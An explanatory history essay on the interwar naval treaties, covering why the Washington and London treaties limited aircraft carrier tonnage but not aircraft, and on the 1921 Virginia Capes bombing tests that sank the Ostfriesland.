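# Why the interwar naval treaties limited carrier tonnage but not aircraft

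## What did the naval treaties limit, and what did they leave out?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit the size of their navies, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. The London treaty of 1930 amended and extended its rules, and a second London treaty, signed in 1936, replaced those rules for its few signatories. The treaties were mainly concerned with battleships. The five powers also limited the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers, but they set no limit on aircraft, whether based on carriers or on land.

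### The battleship race

Nine governments sent delegates to the Washington conference, which opened on 12 November 1921. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came to discuss China and the Far East. The other five held the naval talks, which in practice were between the United States, Britain and Japan, the only major naval powers left after the First World War. The hosts did not invite Germany. According to Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history from the US Navy, they believed that the Treaty of Versailles had already settled German disarmament.

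After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain had to try to match them. Tadashi Nakatani's encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) treats this race as the immediate reason for the American invitation to the conference. The American programme of 1916 called for sixteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the time). By November 1921 the shipyards had finished one, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. American voters, in a deep recession, wanted lower military spending, and the new president, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in a conference that would deliver it.

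Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's Secretary of State, argued for a complete stop to capital ship building. In his opening speech, in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he reasoned that every new programme leads a rival to answer it, so an agreement that only regulated the pace would fail. Since no power would stop alone, the powers had to stop together, write off the money already spent, and share the sacrifice in proportion to their existing naval strength. He proposed that the United States scrap the fifteen unfinished ships and many old ones, Britain give up four new ships and nineteen old ones, and Japan give up seven new and ten old. No power would start another capital ship for at least ten years.

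On his naval experts' advice, Hughes chose capital ship tonnage as the measure for comparing navies. Each navy would get allowances for other types of warship in proportion to that tonnage.

The proposed ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 10:10:6. Japanese naval planners had calculated that they needed at least 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made much the same calculation, which is why their side held out for 60. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overrode his own officers and accepted the lower figure to protect Japan's finances and its relations with Washington. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred the three powers from building new fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific possessions. Britain gave up its numerical lead for parity with the Americans, because a continued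 race might have left the Royal Navy in third place. The British also valued cruisers more than the others did, for guarding the empire's long sea routes, and the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage.

### Ratios, tons and replacement

*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States, sets both quantitative limits, on how much of a weapon a power may have, and qualitative limits, on the size or performance of each one. It limits each power's capital ships to a total of 525,000 tons for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. No capital ship may exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches.

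Short accounts often round the totals down, as Somogyi and Blanton do in giving 500,000 and 300,000 tons. The exact figures in Article IV apply to "replacement tonnage", the fleet each power could have once new ships had replaced old ones. Until then the ratio was only approximate. Britain, for example, could keep 558,950 tons even after completing two new battleships and scrapping four old ones.

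A limit in tons requires an agreed way of weighing a ship, and each navy had its own. The powers settled on standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship, measured by the water she displaces, when she is complete, fully manned and ready for sea. The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds. Standard displacement includes guns, ammunition, provisions, fresh water for the crew and stores "of every description that are intended to be carried in war". It excludes fuel and reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). A navy with oceans to cross could therefore give its ships large fuel capacity without the fuel counting toward its treaty tonnage.

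The treaty let a power replace a capital ship or a carrier twenty years after its completion, and lay the keel of the successor after seventeen. For capital ships, a ten-year holiday also barred new keels until 12 November 1931, with a few exceptions, such as the two British battleships. A power that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately. Each government had to tell the others which ship it was replacing, when it had authorised and laid down the new one, and the new ship's standard displacement and main dimensions. The treaty has no article on inspection, so the powers relied on one another's declarations.

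### The articles on carriers

The American plan of November 1921 proposed a total tonnage for each of three classes covering all warships other than capital ships: cruisers and destroyers together, submarines, and "airplane carriers". Of these three classes, the treaty set a total only for carriers. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The final figures, in Article VII, were about 69 per cent higher for all three countries.

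| Power | Total carrier tonnage | Total capital-ship tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 135,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 315,000 |
| France | 60,000 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 175,000 |

Japan's tonnage limit was three-fifths of the American one for both capital ships and carriers. France and Italy each had a third of the American limit for capital ships and 44 per cent for carriers.

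Part 4 of the treaty's second chapter defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons standard displacement, designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", on which aircraft could both take off and land. Its guns also had to stay within the limits for carriers. The gun limits mattered because the treaty allowed only two types of warship above 10,000 tons, capital ships and carriers. Without them, a navy that had used up its capital ship allowance could have put a flight deck on a heavily gunned ship and counted it as a carrier.

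The treaty's definition of a carrier had a 10,000-ton floor, so smaller ships with flying decks did not count towards the carrier tonnage cap. They fell under the rules for warships of up to 10,000 tons, which limited guns to 8 inches but did not limit the total tonnage of such ships a navy could have.

Article IX limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, so the American and British totals were exactly enough for five carriers of that size, and the Japanese total for three. As an exception, a power could build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons each if it stayed within its total, and to save money it could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. France and Italy could each build only one carrier that large, because two would have exceeded their totals, and one would leave room for a single carrier of 27,000 tons. The United States used the exception for *Lexington*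 and *Saratoga*, which it had begun as battlecruisers and commissioned as carriers in 1927. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which had been on Hughes's list of ships to scrap.

No carrier could mount a gun with a caliber above 8 inches. The number of guns was limited only if any exceeded 6 inches. In that case, a carrier could have at most ten guns, or eight if she belonged to the 33,000-ton class, not counting anti-aircraft guns and guns of 5 inches or less.

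Article VIII classed all carrier tonnage in service or under construction on 12 November 1921 as "experimental" and allowed a power to replace it at any time without waiting twenty years. Somogyi and Blanton list *Argus*, *Eagle*, *Furious*, *Hermes*, the American *Langley* and the Japanese *Hōshō* among these ships and describe them as exempt from the carrier limits. But the article waives only the age rule, and it requires that replacement take place "within the total tonnage limit". The powers could therefore scrap their first carriers early and use the tonnage for better ones.

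### What had no limit

The 1922 treaty mentions aircraft in only a few ways, none of which restricts the aircraft themselves. It refers to them as what carriers carry and as a danger to other ships. A power could rebuild its old capital ships only to protect them against air and submarine attack, and could add up to 3,000 tons to each for that purpose. The scrapping rules also required navies to remove "landing and flying-off platforms and all other aviation accessories" from condemned ships, along with the guns and wireless sets. Paragraph 27 of the earlier American plan had proposed no limit on naval aircraft, on the ground that commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for naval use.

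The five powers therefore left all of the following free:

- the number of aircraft on a carrier (her aircraft complement), and the number that a navy owned altogether;
- the types of aircraft, and the bombs or torpedoes they carried;
- their performance, meaning speed, range and load;
- aircraft on battleships and cruisers;
- land-based naval aviation, which covers every aircraft that attacks or watches ships but flies from an airfield or a harbour.

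Article XIV forbade governments to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches, but the treaty had no such rule for civil aeroplanes. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval repair facilities at Pacific bases, which might have hindered the construction of an air station on one of the listed islands. It did not mention aircraft or airfields, and it did not apply to the powers' home territory.

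The one indirect restraint on aircraft was that, on a plain reading, their weight counted towards a ship's standard displacement, because they were among the stores and implements she carried in war. The definition does not make clear whether petrol for the aircraft counted as "fuel", which was excluded. However, a ship's weight only loosely limits how many aircraft she can operate, and does not limit how good they are.

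The powers expected technology to advance, and in Article XXI they agreed to meet after eight years to consider what treaty changes those advances required.

### The London treaties of 1930 and 1936

The same five powers signed the first London treaty on 22 April 1930. It mainly set totals for the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, which the Washington delegates had failed to do. It kept the 1922 totals for carriers but changed which ships counted towards them. Article 3, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defined a carrier as any surface warship designed specifically to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Carriers under 10,000 tons therefore now counted too, and they could carry no gun above 6.1 inches.

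The treaty also created a new gap. A cruiser with a landing deck did not count as a carrier unless she was designed exclusively for aircraft, and the three largest navies could fit such decks to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage. For the United States, which was allowed 323,500 tons of cruisers, a quarter was nearly 81,000 tons. That equalled 60 per cent of its carrier cap, and none of it counted against the cap. The definition of a carrier also excluded seaplane carriers, whose aircraft land on water. The treaty exempted three of them by name: the French *Commandant Teste*, the Australian *Albatross* and the Italian *Miraglia*.

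The 1930 treaty does specify a number of aircraft in its rules for auxiliaries such as supply ships and transports. These ships were exempt from all limits unless they had certain warlike features, one of which was gear for launching aircraft on a ship designed to operate more than three of them at sea. The drafters were willing to count aircraft here, but only to classify the ship.

The Washington Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan had given the required two years' notice in December 1934. Only the United States, France, and Britain with its Dominions and India signed the second London treaty, on 25 March 1936. As printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it again widened the definition of a carrier, this time to any surface warship "designed or adapted primarily" for carrying and operating aircraft at sea, with or without a flight deck. This brought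 in seaplane carriers. The treaty limited each carrier to a standard displacement of 23,000 tons and guns of no more than 6.1 inches, but it did not limit any power's total carrier tonnage. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, explained this omission to the Senate committee considering the treaty. Japan had demanded the same upper limit for all powers and had left the conference when the others refused to negotiate on that basis. Of the powers present, only Britain and the United States were willing to keep the old ratios.

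The remaining qualitative limits were also weaker than they look. Under Article 25, if a power outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, any signatory could exceed them too after announcing its intention and consulting for three months. Japan was outside the treaty, and in 1937 and 1938 it laid down two carriers of about 25,000 tons each.

The 1936 treaty added one rule about carriers' aircraft. At least four months before laying a carrier's keel, a government had to tell the other signatories approximately how many aircraft the ship would have room for, along with other particulars such as her length, designed speed and torpedo tubes. The treaty did not limit the number of aircraft.

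## What did the 1921 bombing tests show?

On 21 July 1921, less than four months before the Washington conference opened, US Army bombers sank the former German battleship *Ostfriesland* at anchor off the Virginia Capes, at the mouth of Chesapeake Bay. She was the largest target in a series of tests that the US Navy held there that summer. The sinking proved that aircraft could destroy an armoured battleship with bombs alone, but it showed much less about how they would fare against one that was under way, with a crew to pump out water and with guns and fighters to defend her.

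### What the Navy and the Army wanted to learn

The Navy had already tested explosives on a battleship in October and November 1920. It exploded TNT charges on the deck of the old *Indiana* and in the water at measured distances from her, and had aircraft drop inert bombs on her. The Navy concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put her completely out of action, according to The National Interest's *You Should Know the Exact Day Navy Battleships Became Obsolete*.

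Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, assistant chief of the Army Air Service, wanted to merge Army and Navy aviation into one independent air force, and his best-known argument was that aircraft could sink battleships. In February 1921 he told a House committee that aircraft could damage, destroy or sink any surface ship the Navy had, although the New York Herald reported that he did not propose to abandon battleships "at present". That month the Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, urged the country to keep building battleships. According to the Waikato Times article *United States' Navy* (1921), the board thought it very unwise to rely on aircraft or submarines as replacements.

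The targets came from the surrendered German fleet, which the Allies had divided up on condition that each of them destroyed or disarmed its share by 9 August 1921. The American share was a battleship, a cruiser, three destroyers and six submarines. The Navy had planned the tests by December 1920 and invited the Army to join in February. Captain Alfred Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft, directed the flying, and Mitchell led the Army's contingent. In his 1959 memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, Johnson complained that popular accounts had made Mitchell the only participant. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *1921 Virginia Capes Bombing Tests* (2012) supports him, stating that the Navy took part at least as much as the Army.

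The two services met in May to settle the rules, and the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921) preserves the minutes. The Navy wanted a weapons experiment in which aircraft would attack each large ship with small bombs first and then heavier ones, and a board of officers would go aboard between attacks to record the damage. Captain W. C. Watts explained that a 2,000-pound bomb would sink a destroyer at once and teach the Navy nothing. Mitchell wanted to attack as he would in war, following up each success without a pause, and the Navy let him do so with the destroyer.

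The Army had insisted on the right to score at least two hits on the battleship with its 2,000-pound bomb, the heaviest in service. The Navy agreed, but aircraft were to drop large bombs one at a time, and the fleet's commander would decide when they had scored enough hits. Mitchell also asked for live torpedoes but did not get them.

Mitchell also objected to the site. The Navy had picked water about 50 fathoms (300 feet) deep, 60 to 70 miles from the Army's base at Langley Field. He preferred a spot off Cape Hatteras, 30 miles from land, where a bomber could get home on one engine. He said each bomber cost $60,000 or $70,000 and would be lost if it came down in the sea. The Navy would have needed to set up another base there, so it kept its site and stationed destroyers every seven miles along the route to guide the aircraft and rescue their crews. By the end of the second meeting, Mitchell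 called the arrangements satisfactory.

### The targets and the results

Johnson (1921) gave the number of bombs and hits for each ship in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, an October article for an aviation magazine. Other accounts differ from his by a few bombs.

| Target | Date (1921) | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine *U-117* | 21 June | 12 of 163 lb | 2 | Sank in 12 minutes |
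| Old battleship *Iowa*, under way | 29 June | 80 dummies | 2 | No explosives used |
| Destroyer *G-102* | 13 July | 44 of 25 lb, then 44 of 300 lb | 21, then 3 | Sank |
| Cruiser *Frankfurt* | 18 July | 74 of 250 to 600 lb | 12 | Sank |
| Battleship *Ostfriesland* | 20–21 July | 57 of 250 to 1,000 lb, then 7 of 2,000 lb | 16, then 0 | Sank |

The small ships sank quickly. Johnson thought 163-pound bombs heavy enough for any submarine and advised bombs of at least 500 pounds against a light cruiser. That advice was based partly on results from faulty bombs, since none of the five 250-pound Navy bombs that hit the *Frankfurt* exploded. The sequence of bombs dropped on the destroyer was clear, but the damage they caused was uncertain because no board examined her before she sank.

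The tests on the *Ostfriesland* lasted two days. On 20 July Navy and Army aircraft dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds and hit her 13 times. The inspectors found little serious damage from the hits, but bombs that had burst in the water beside her had opened leaks below the waterline. Overnight, water partly flooded her engine and boiler rooms, and by morning her stern was three feet lower and she leaned five degrees to port.

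The next morning Army bombers dropped five bombs of the 1,000-pound class and hit her with three, again without vital damage. In the final attack they dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit, but three burst close enough to do extensive damage to the hull, one of them just under the port side of the stern. She rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first of the seven fell, by Johnson's timing, or 14 minutes according to Aviation Week (1921). She had already been flooding for most of a day with nobody aboard to stop it, so the result does not show how many 2,000-pound bombs an intact battleship could have survived.

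Only the *Iowa* test had a moving target. The Navy steered her by radio from another ship, and the aircraft had to search for her in a long stretch of sea 50 to 100 miles from the coast. According to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, an Army airship found her in about two hours, and thirteen seaplanes used radio to converge on her and bombed her from 4,000 feet, twice the usual height in the other tests. She was zigzagging at only 6 knots, less than a third of the speed of the newest American battleships. Most of the misses fell around her bow, so the crews probably overestimated even that speed.

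Critics emphasized that only two of the 80 bombs hit, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Johnson replied that the *Ostfriesland*, a larger ship, would have been hit by 15 of the same bombs, or about 19 per cent, and that the critics had ignored the damage a miss could do. His adjustment for the target's size is fair, but a faster ship would have been harder to hit.

Mitchell had declined to send bombers against the *Iowa* because he thought an attack without live bombs was meaningless. In September, Army aircraft alone attacked another old American battleship, the *Alabama*, in the shallow waters of Chesapeake Bay. The captions listed in Footage Farm's *U.S. Army Air Force Service Test Bombing Warships* (1921) describe a chemical bomb bursting on her forward deck and the use of smoke bombs near Tangier Island. Johnson had noted that summer that nobody knew how far gas would spread inside a ship steaming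 into the wind, and he suspected that the ventilation system would help spread it. The test could not settle this, because the *Alabama* was lying still with her ventilators off. She also sank, but because she was obsolete and undefended, her sinking added little to what the *Ostfriesland* tests had already shown about explosives.

### Why the misses did more damage than the hits

A bomb that explodes on an open deck wastes most of its force, because the gas expands upward into the air, which hardly resists it. Water is about 800 times as dense as air and barely compresses, so a bomb that bursts a few feet under the surface beside a ship sends a sharp pressure wave into her side, and the expanding gas then drives a mass of water against the same plates. A battleship's thick side armour reaches only a short way below the waterline. Below the armour, the plates buckle and their seams open,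 often along many feet of hull at once. Johnson compared the effect to that of a mine of the same size in the same place.

The peak pressure rises roughly with the cube root of the charge and falls roughly in proportion to distance:

P ∝ W^(1/3) / R

Here P is the peak pressure, W the weight of explosive and R the distance from the hull. Eight times the explosive produces about the same pressure at twice the distance, so a bigger bomb gives the pilot a wider margin for error. The bomb also needs a delayed-action fuse, or it will burst on the surface and waste its force as it would on deck.

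Johnson and Mitchell expected this result. During target practice that spring, a 100-pound bomb had fallen near the minesweeper *Sandpiper*, and the shock travelled through the ship's pipes and made the condenser leak. Johnson recalled telling Mitchell about it before the tests, and they agreed that near misses would probably do more harm than direct hits.

The direct hits did so little partly because the bombs did not fall far enough to gain much speed. Without air resistance, a bomb dropped from height h would reach a speed equal to the square root of 2gh, where g is the acceleration of gravity. That is about 500 feet per second from 4,000 feet, which is also Johnson's figure, and only about 360 from 2,000 feet. Johnson estimated that a 1,000-pound bomb would have to fall 30,000 or 40,000 feet to reach its greatest possible speed, about 1,100 feet per second. No bomb that hit the *Ostfriesland*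 went through her armoured deck. At the May meetings, a naval officer said this deck was just over two inches thick, and nearly three towards the stern. The Navy had also planned tests with specially prepared armour-piercing bombs and with long-range gunfire, but carried out neither. The summer's results therefore cannot show what a heavy bomb would have done if it had exploded inside a battleship.

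### The quarrel over the meaning

General Charles Menoher, the head of the Air Service, concluded that a bomb from an aircraft could sink a battleship. Naval officers replied that everyone already knew this, and that in war the *Ostfriesland* would have survived almost unharmed. Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) reported both opinions. The observers' report, which Johnson quoted, listed the objections: ships at anchor with no crews, no anti-aircraft fire and no fighters to protect them, good summer weather, low bombing heights, and a line of destroyers to guide the aircraft. It still concluded that "the airplane is a powerful weapon of offense", because every ship that aircraft had attacked with live bombs had sunk.

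The ships had no crews, which biased the tests in both directions. Men with pumps could have slowed the flooding that weakened the *Ostfriesland* overnight. But the tests left out what bombs would have done to those men, and to the communications and running machinery they needed to fight. Johnson thought the ships would probably have been out of action well before they sank, though he admitted that nobody could be certain.

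The lack of defences mattered more. Johnson pointed out that slow, heavy bombers could not survive against fast, light fighters, so a fleet with its own fighters would be well protected. Anti-aircraft guns were a weaker argument for the Navy. By his later account, tests before the Second World War showed that guns could seldom bring down high-flying aircraft. This changed only with electronic fire control and the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell as it passes close to its target.

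Mitchell was also accused of breaking the rules. According to Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, which is sympathetic to the Navy, his aircraft ignored signals to cease fire. Johnson's 1921 article does not mention this, but he later noted that he had deliberately left out controversies and Mitchell. The Army had some justification on the last attack, since the Navy had promised it two hits with the 2,000-pound bomb and it had scored none. If Mitchell's crews did ignore the signals, they deprived the Navy of what it most wanted, a record of the damage after each stage, but the bombs still sank the ship.

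The Navy's strongest argument was distance from land. Every live bomb that sank a ship that summer came from a shore-based aircraft. Johnson accepted that such aircraft could sink ships 100 to 200 miles out, and he expected them to largely replace coastal fortifications. Beyond that range, aircraft needed carriers. The United States had none in service, and only the lightest aircraft could land on one. Those aircraft could not lift a torpedo or a bomb heavy enough to seriously damage an armoured ship. So in October 1921 the Navy's commander of the tests saw the carrier as a base for scouts, fighters, and aircraft that spotted the fall of shells.

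### The Joint Board's verdict

In August, the Joint Army and Navy Board, a committee of senior officers who advised both services, reported that the tests did not prove the battleship obsolete, according to JFK+50's blog post *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021). The board accepted that the bombs had overcome the ships' built-in protection, but warned that darkness, fog and bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find a fleet. A press cable of 19 August, printed in Dominion's *Chief Defence at Sea* (1921), reported that the board still ranked the battleship first in the nation's defence at sea and urged the development of air services as "vital adjuncts".

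Newspapers friendly to Mitchell derided the board for this, but its position was reasonable given the evidence. In one test, a bomber hit a slow-moving target only twice in 80 attempts, which was hardly enough to dismiss the battleship. The verdict's weakness was that it rested on aircraft as they were in 1921. The board's main doubts were about their range and ability to find the target, and nothing in the tests suggested that these would not improve.

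### Later trials

Army aircraft sank two more old battleships, *New Jersey* and *Virginia*, in 1923. Both were older than the *Ostfriesland*, so the attacks gave no better idea of how a new battleship would fare.

The treaty gave the Navy a better test of that question by requiring it to destroy the unfinished battleship *Washington*. Her hull had the underwater protection of the newest American designs, with several layers of compartments behind the outer plates to absorb an explosion. In November 1924 the Navy set off charges against her hull and in the water close alongside, to imitate torpedoes and near misses by bombs. By the usual account, it used two torpedo-sized charges of 400 pounds and three 2,000-pound bombs. She took on some water and leaned slightly, but she stayed afloat for days with no crew aboard, until the battleship *Texas* sank her with 14-inch shells.

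The trial shows that the *Ostfriesland*, a prewar German design, was a poor guide to how easily a near miss would sink the latest ships. But the Navy placed the charges itself, so the trial measured the strength of a hull and not how often aircraft could put a bomb that close to a moving ship.

A later Navy board agreed with the Joint Board. In the report summarised in Time's *Direct Hits*, it examined both direct hits and bursts alongside a ship, and denied that aircraft were a serious menace to the battleship, which it called "the element of ultimate force in the fleet".

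In December 1941 Japanese land-based aircraft sank two British capital ships that were under way, manned and firing back, conditions the 1921 tests had lacked. Johnson maintained in 1959 that the Navy had still been right about high-altitude bombing. He had heard that high-flying Japanese bombers never hit an American warship under way, and he attributed the sinkings of such ships to dive bombers, torpedo aircraft and suicide attacks. The live tests of 1921 had included none of these. Soon afterward, however, one of his own squadrons made practice torpedo attacks on four battleships steaming at 17 knots, and he remembered that it made "a fine score".

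### What the delegates knew in November 1921

The conference delegates, or at least their naval advisers, almost certainly knew of the tests. The Wisconsin Veterans Museum's *The Admirals Wept* records that foreign observers watched them from the transport *Henderson*. The Joint Board's report was in print by 5 September, on the orders of the Secretary of War and the acting Secretary of the Navy (Aviation and Aircraft Journal, 1921). When a member of Parliament asked the Admiralty in May 1922 to publish the report as an official paper, the reply was that the American press had already printed it the previous autumn and that members could have typed copies (Hansard, 1922). Britain and France had also run their own weapons trials on surrendered battleships.

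There is far less evidence that the delegates used the tests in their arguments. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the official report of New Zealand's delegate, discusses the danger from aircraft but does not mention the *Ostfriesland*.

The only provision in the treaty that addresses the threat is the allowance of 3,000 tons a ship for protecting existing capital ships. Salmond described the two permitted additions as a thicker armoured deck against aircraft and a bulge or blister, an extra outer compartment along the underwater hull that makes a torpedo or mine explode farther from the ship's vital parts. A ship of 27,500 tons could grow by 11 per cent. Across the eighteen capital ships that the United States kept, the allowance came to 54,000 tons, as much as two carriers of the ordinary maximum size.

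The two additions match the two ways a bomb could damage a ship, and the bulge protected the part of the hull where the *Ostfriesland* had failed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the tests led to the rule. The bulge was a defence against torpedoes, and the submarines of the First World War were reason enough to allow it. The deck armour is better evidence because, by Salmond's account, it was meant to protect against aircraft. Still, the earlier experiments on the *Indiana*, or the general expectation that aircraft would improve, could have led the delegates to the same clause.

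The conference did not extend the precaution to the aircraft themselves, although one of its committees studied the question. Salmond regretted this in July 1922. He observed that the growing power of aircraft made the future value of the limited fleets uncertain. He wrote that the treaty restricted the battleship but not "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter".

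## Why did the Washington Conference cap carriers and not aircraft?

The American plan that Hughes presented on 12 November 1921 already included a limit on total carrier tonnage but none on aircraft, though it covered both under the heading "airplane carriers and aircraft". In the last days of December, the delegates raised the carrier limit, and a committee of experts reported that it could find no workable limit on aircraft.

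The delegates limited carriers largely because a carrier was a big warship, and leaving any class of big warship unlimited would have weakened the limits on battleships. They left aircraft unlimited because their experts believed that any country could turn civil aeroplanes into military ones. That belief was partly right in 1922, but the delegates also had other reasons not to examine it closely.

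### The carrier total in the American plan

Harding and Hughes set out the tonnage allowances that the American naval advisers had fixed in proportion to battleships. After scrapping, the United States would keep about 500,000 tons of capital ships and could have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of carriers. Britain would get the same allowances, and Japan six-tenths of each. The carrier allowance was the smallest of the four, at 16 per cent of the capital ship tonnage.

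The plan does not explain the choice of 80,000 tons. At first, the figure would not have forced any power to give up a ship. Each power could finish the carriers it had already laid down and build up to its total, and a power over its total could keep the excess until it began to replace old ships. Only a few carriers existed, and most were conversions from other kinds of ship.

Under the plan, no surface ship built to replace an auxiliary, a category that included carriers, could mount a gun larger than 8 inches. So the drafters had thought of carriers as possible gun platforms from the start.

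The plan exempted vessels "readily convertible from merchant vessels" from the tonnage limits. But it called for rules on preparing merchant ships for war, on the grounds that merchant fleets become more important as navies shrink. Civil aircraft were also easy to convert, but the plan gave this as a reason to propose no rules for them.

### How the other limits failed

The treaty set a total tonnage limit for only one auxiliary class, aircraft carriers. Salmond explains that the limits proposed for the other classes were dropped because of disagreement over submarines.

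The British delegation wanted to abolish submarines. It argued from the war just ended that a country with a submarine fleet would inevitably use it against non-combatants. The other powers would not agree. Britain then refused to accept any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and other ships it could use to hunt submarines. During the debate it disclosed that an average of only nine or ten German submarines had been operating near the British coast at any one time, and that the Royal Navy had needed at least three thousand anti-submarine craft to deal with them, or roughly three hundred for each submarine. Britain therefore had good reason to fear a limit on anti-submarine craft without a limit on submarines.

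Carriers caused no such dispute, because no government had yet built its defence around them and nobody had evidence from the war of what a fleet of them would do. A power that found its allowance too small could also ask for more without threatening the others much, and this happened.

### The session of 30 December

On the morning of Friday 30 December, the naval committee discussed cruisers. Every power except France, whose delegates were waiting for instructions, accepted a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship. The committee took up carriers that afternoon. The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference*, a cable sent the next day, reports both discussions.

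Italy's Admiral Acton complained that the proposed allowance would give his country only one carrier, when it needed two to keep at least one always in commission. He therefore asked for double the allowance, on condition that no other Mediterranean power received more. *Cruiser Maximum* (1922), another press report of the session, reports the same request, which came to 54,000 tons.

Admiral de Bon of France asked for three ships of 20,000 tons, two for European waters and one for the colonies, where the French thought aircraft would be useful for police work. Admiral Kato also found Japan's allowance too low and asked for three ships totalling 81,000 tons. Hughes, who was chairing, observed that the requests reflected the capital ship ratio. The committee then agreed on the totals that went into the treaty.

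| Power | American plan, 12 November | Requested, 30 December | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,000 tons | none reported | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 80,000 | none reported | 135,000 |
| Japan | 48,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| France | left for later | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | left for later | 54,000 | 60,000 |

The requests explain most of the increase. Each of the three smaller navies decided how many carriers it wanted, then calculated the tonnage. The number of ships mattered because carriers spend part of their lives under repair. A navy with only one would have none available for months at a time, but with two it could usually send one to sea. Under a limit of 27,000 tons per ship, Hughes's figure of 48,000 tons would have given Japan one full-size carrier and a smaller one.

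The American and British totals probably followed from the Japanese one. If Japan has 81,000 tons and the ratio is 10:10:6, the other two must have 135,000 tons each, which equals five ships of 27,000 tons. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the cables contain no American or British request. The committee may instead have begun with five ships for the largest navies and derived three for Japan. Either way, the ratio stayed the same while the tonnage limits rose by more than two-thirds. The carrier allowance rose from 16 per cent of the capital ship allowance to just over a quarter.

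Italy got more tonnage than it had asked for. Its condition about the Mediterranean gave it parity with France, so when France got extra tonnage for a colonial carrier, Italy gained another 6,000 tons too. Nobody seems to have objected to any of the increases, which made no difference in the short term because none of the powers was close to its new total.

At the session that capped carriers, Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, stressed that they were still experimental. The committee agreed to draft a proposal on replacement that took this into account, and the treaty's rule that existing carriers counted as experimental appears to have come from that discussion. The rule let navies replace flawed early carriers before they were twenty years old.

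### Guns under a flight deck

The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each, equal to nearly four battleships of the maximum size, and allowed Japan the equivalent of more than two. A government that put heavy guns on those hulls and called them carriers could have upset the 10:10:6 ratio that the delegates had spent six weeks negotiating.

The treaty's gun limits for carriers kept navies from passing off capital ships as carriers. Any ship over 10,000 tons that exceeded those limits was defined as a capital ship, and its tonnage counted toward its owner's capital-ship total.

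These rules suggest that the drafters were more concerned with preventing disguised battleships than with limiting naval aviation. The 1922 definition of a carrier excluded ships of up to 10,000 tons, so they could carry any number of aircraft without counting toward the carrier total. A ship that small could launch aircraft from a flight deck but could not pass for a battleship. The treaty also allowed battlecruisers due for scrapping to be converted into carriers, which let the Americans and Japanese keep some of the value of very large hulls without the big guns.

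Still, the carrier total did more than prevent cheating, which the gun rules would have done without it. Acton, de Bon and Kato all said their navies wanted carriers for flying, and enough of them to keep some at sea. The total kept the proportions between fleets in a new kind of ship before any navy had a lead. That afternoon, nobody is reported to have raised the question of how many aircraft each carrier should hold, although that number would determine how much the tonnage was worth.

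### What the aircraft experts concluded

The conference had already settled the question of aircraft by then. It had set up a committee of aviation experts from the five naval powers, whose report was ready on 29 December, one day before the carrier session. Aviation (1922), an American trade magazine, printed the report a month later and described it as covering the limitation of aircraft "as to Numbers, Character and Use".

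Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921) reported the experts' findings in a short cable. The experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes any nation should have because, they said, no one could limit the number of peacetime aeroplanes that a country might easily convert into war machines. They also thought that five powers could not sensibly write rules for air warfare by themselves, and that a wider conference should consider the rules. They made no concrete proposals.

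The experts recommended no limit on aircraft because they saw no acceptable way to set one. If the treaty had limited only military aeroplanes, a country with a large civil air fleet could have exceeded its limit within days of a war starting by putting those aeroplanes to military use. The treaty would then have shifted strength towards whichever country had the most airliners. Preventing this would have meant limiting civil aeroplanes too, but no government wanted a naval treaty to limit its mail and passenger aeroplanes.

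The experts made one exception, for airships. An airship large enough to matter in war was several hundred feet long and needed a shed of the same size, and very few firms could build such airships. A foreign observer could count them, civil and military together, almost as easily as battleships. The conference did not act on this exception, and the treaty does not limit airships either. But the exception shows that the experts objected to limits on machines that were small, cheap and useful in peacetime, not to limits on all flying machines.

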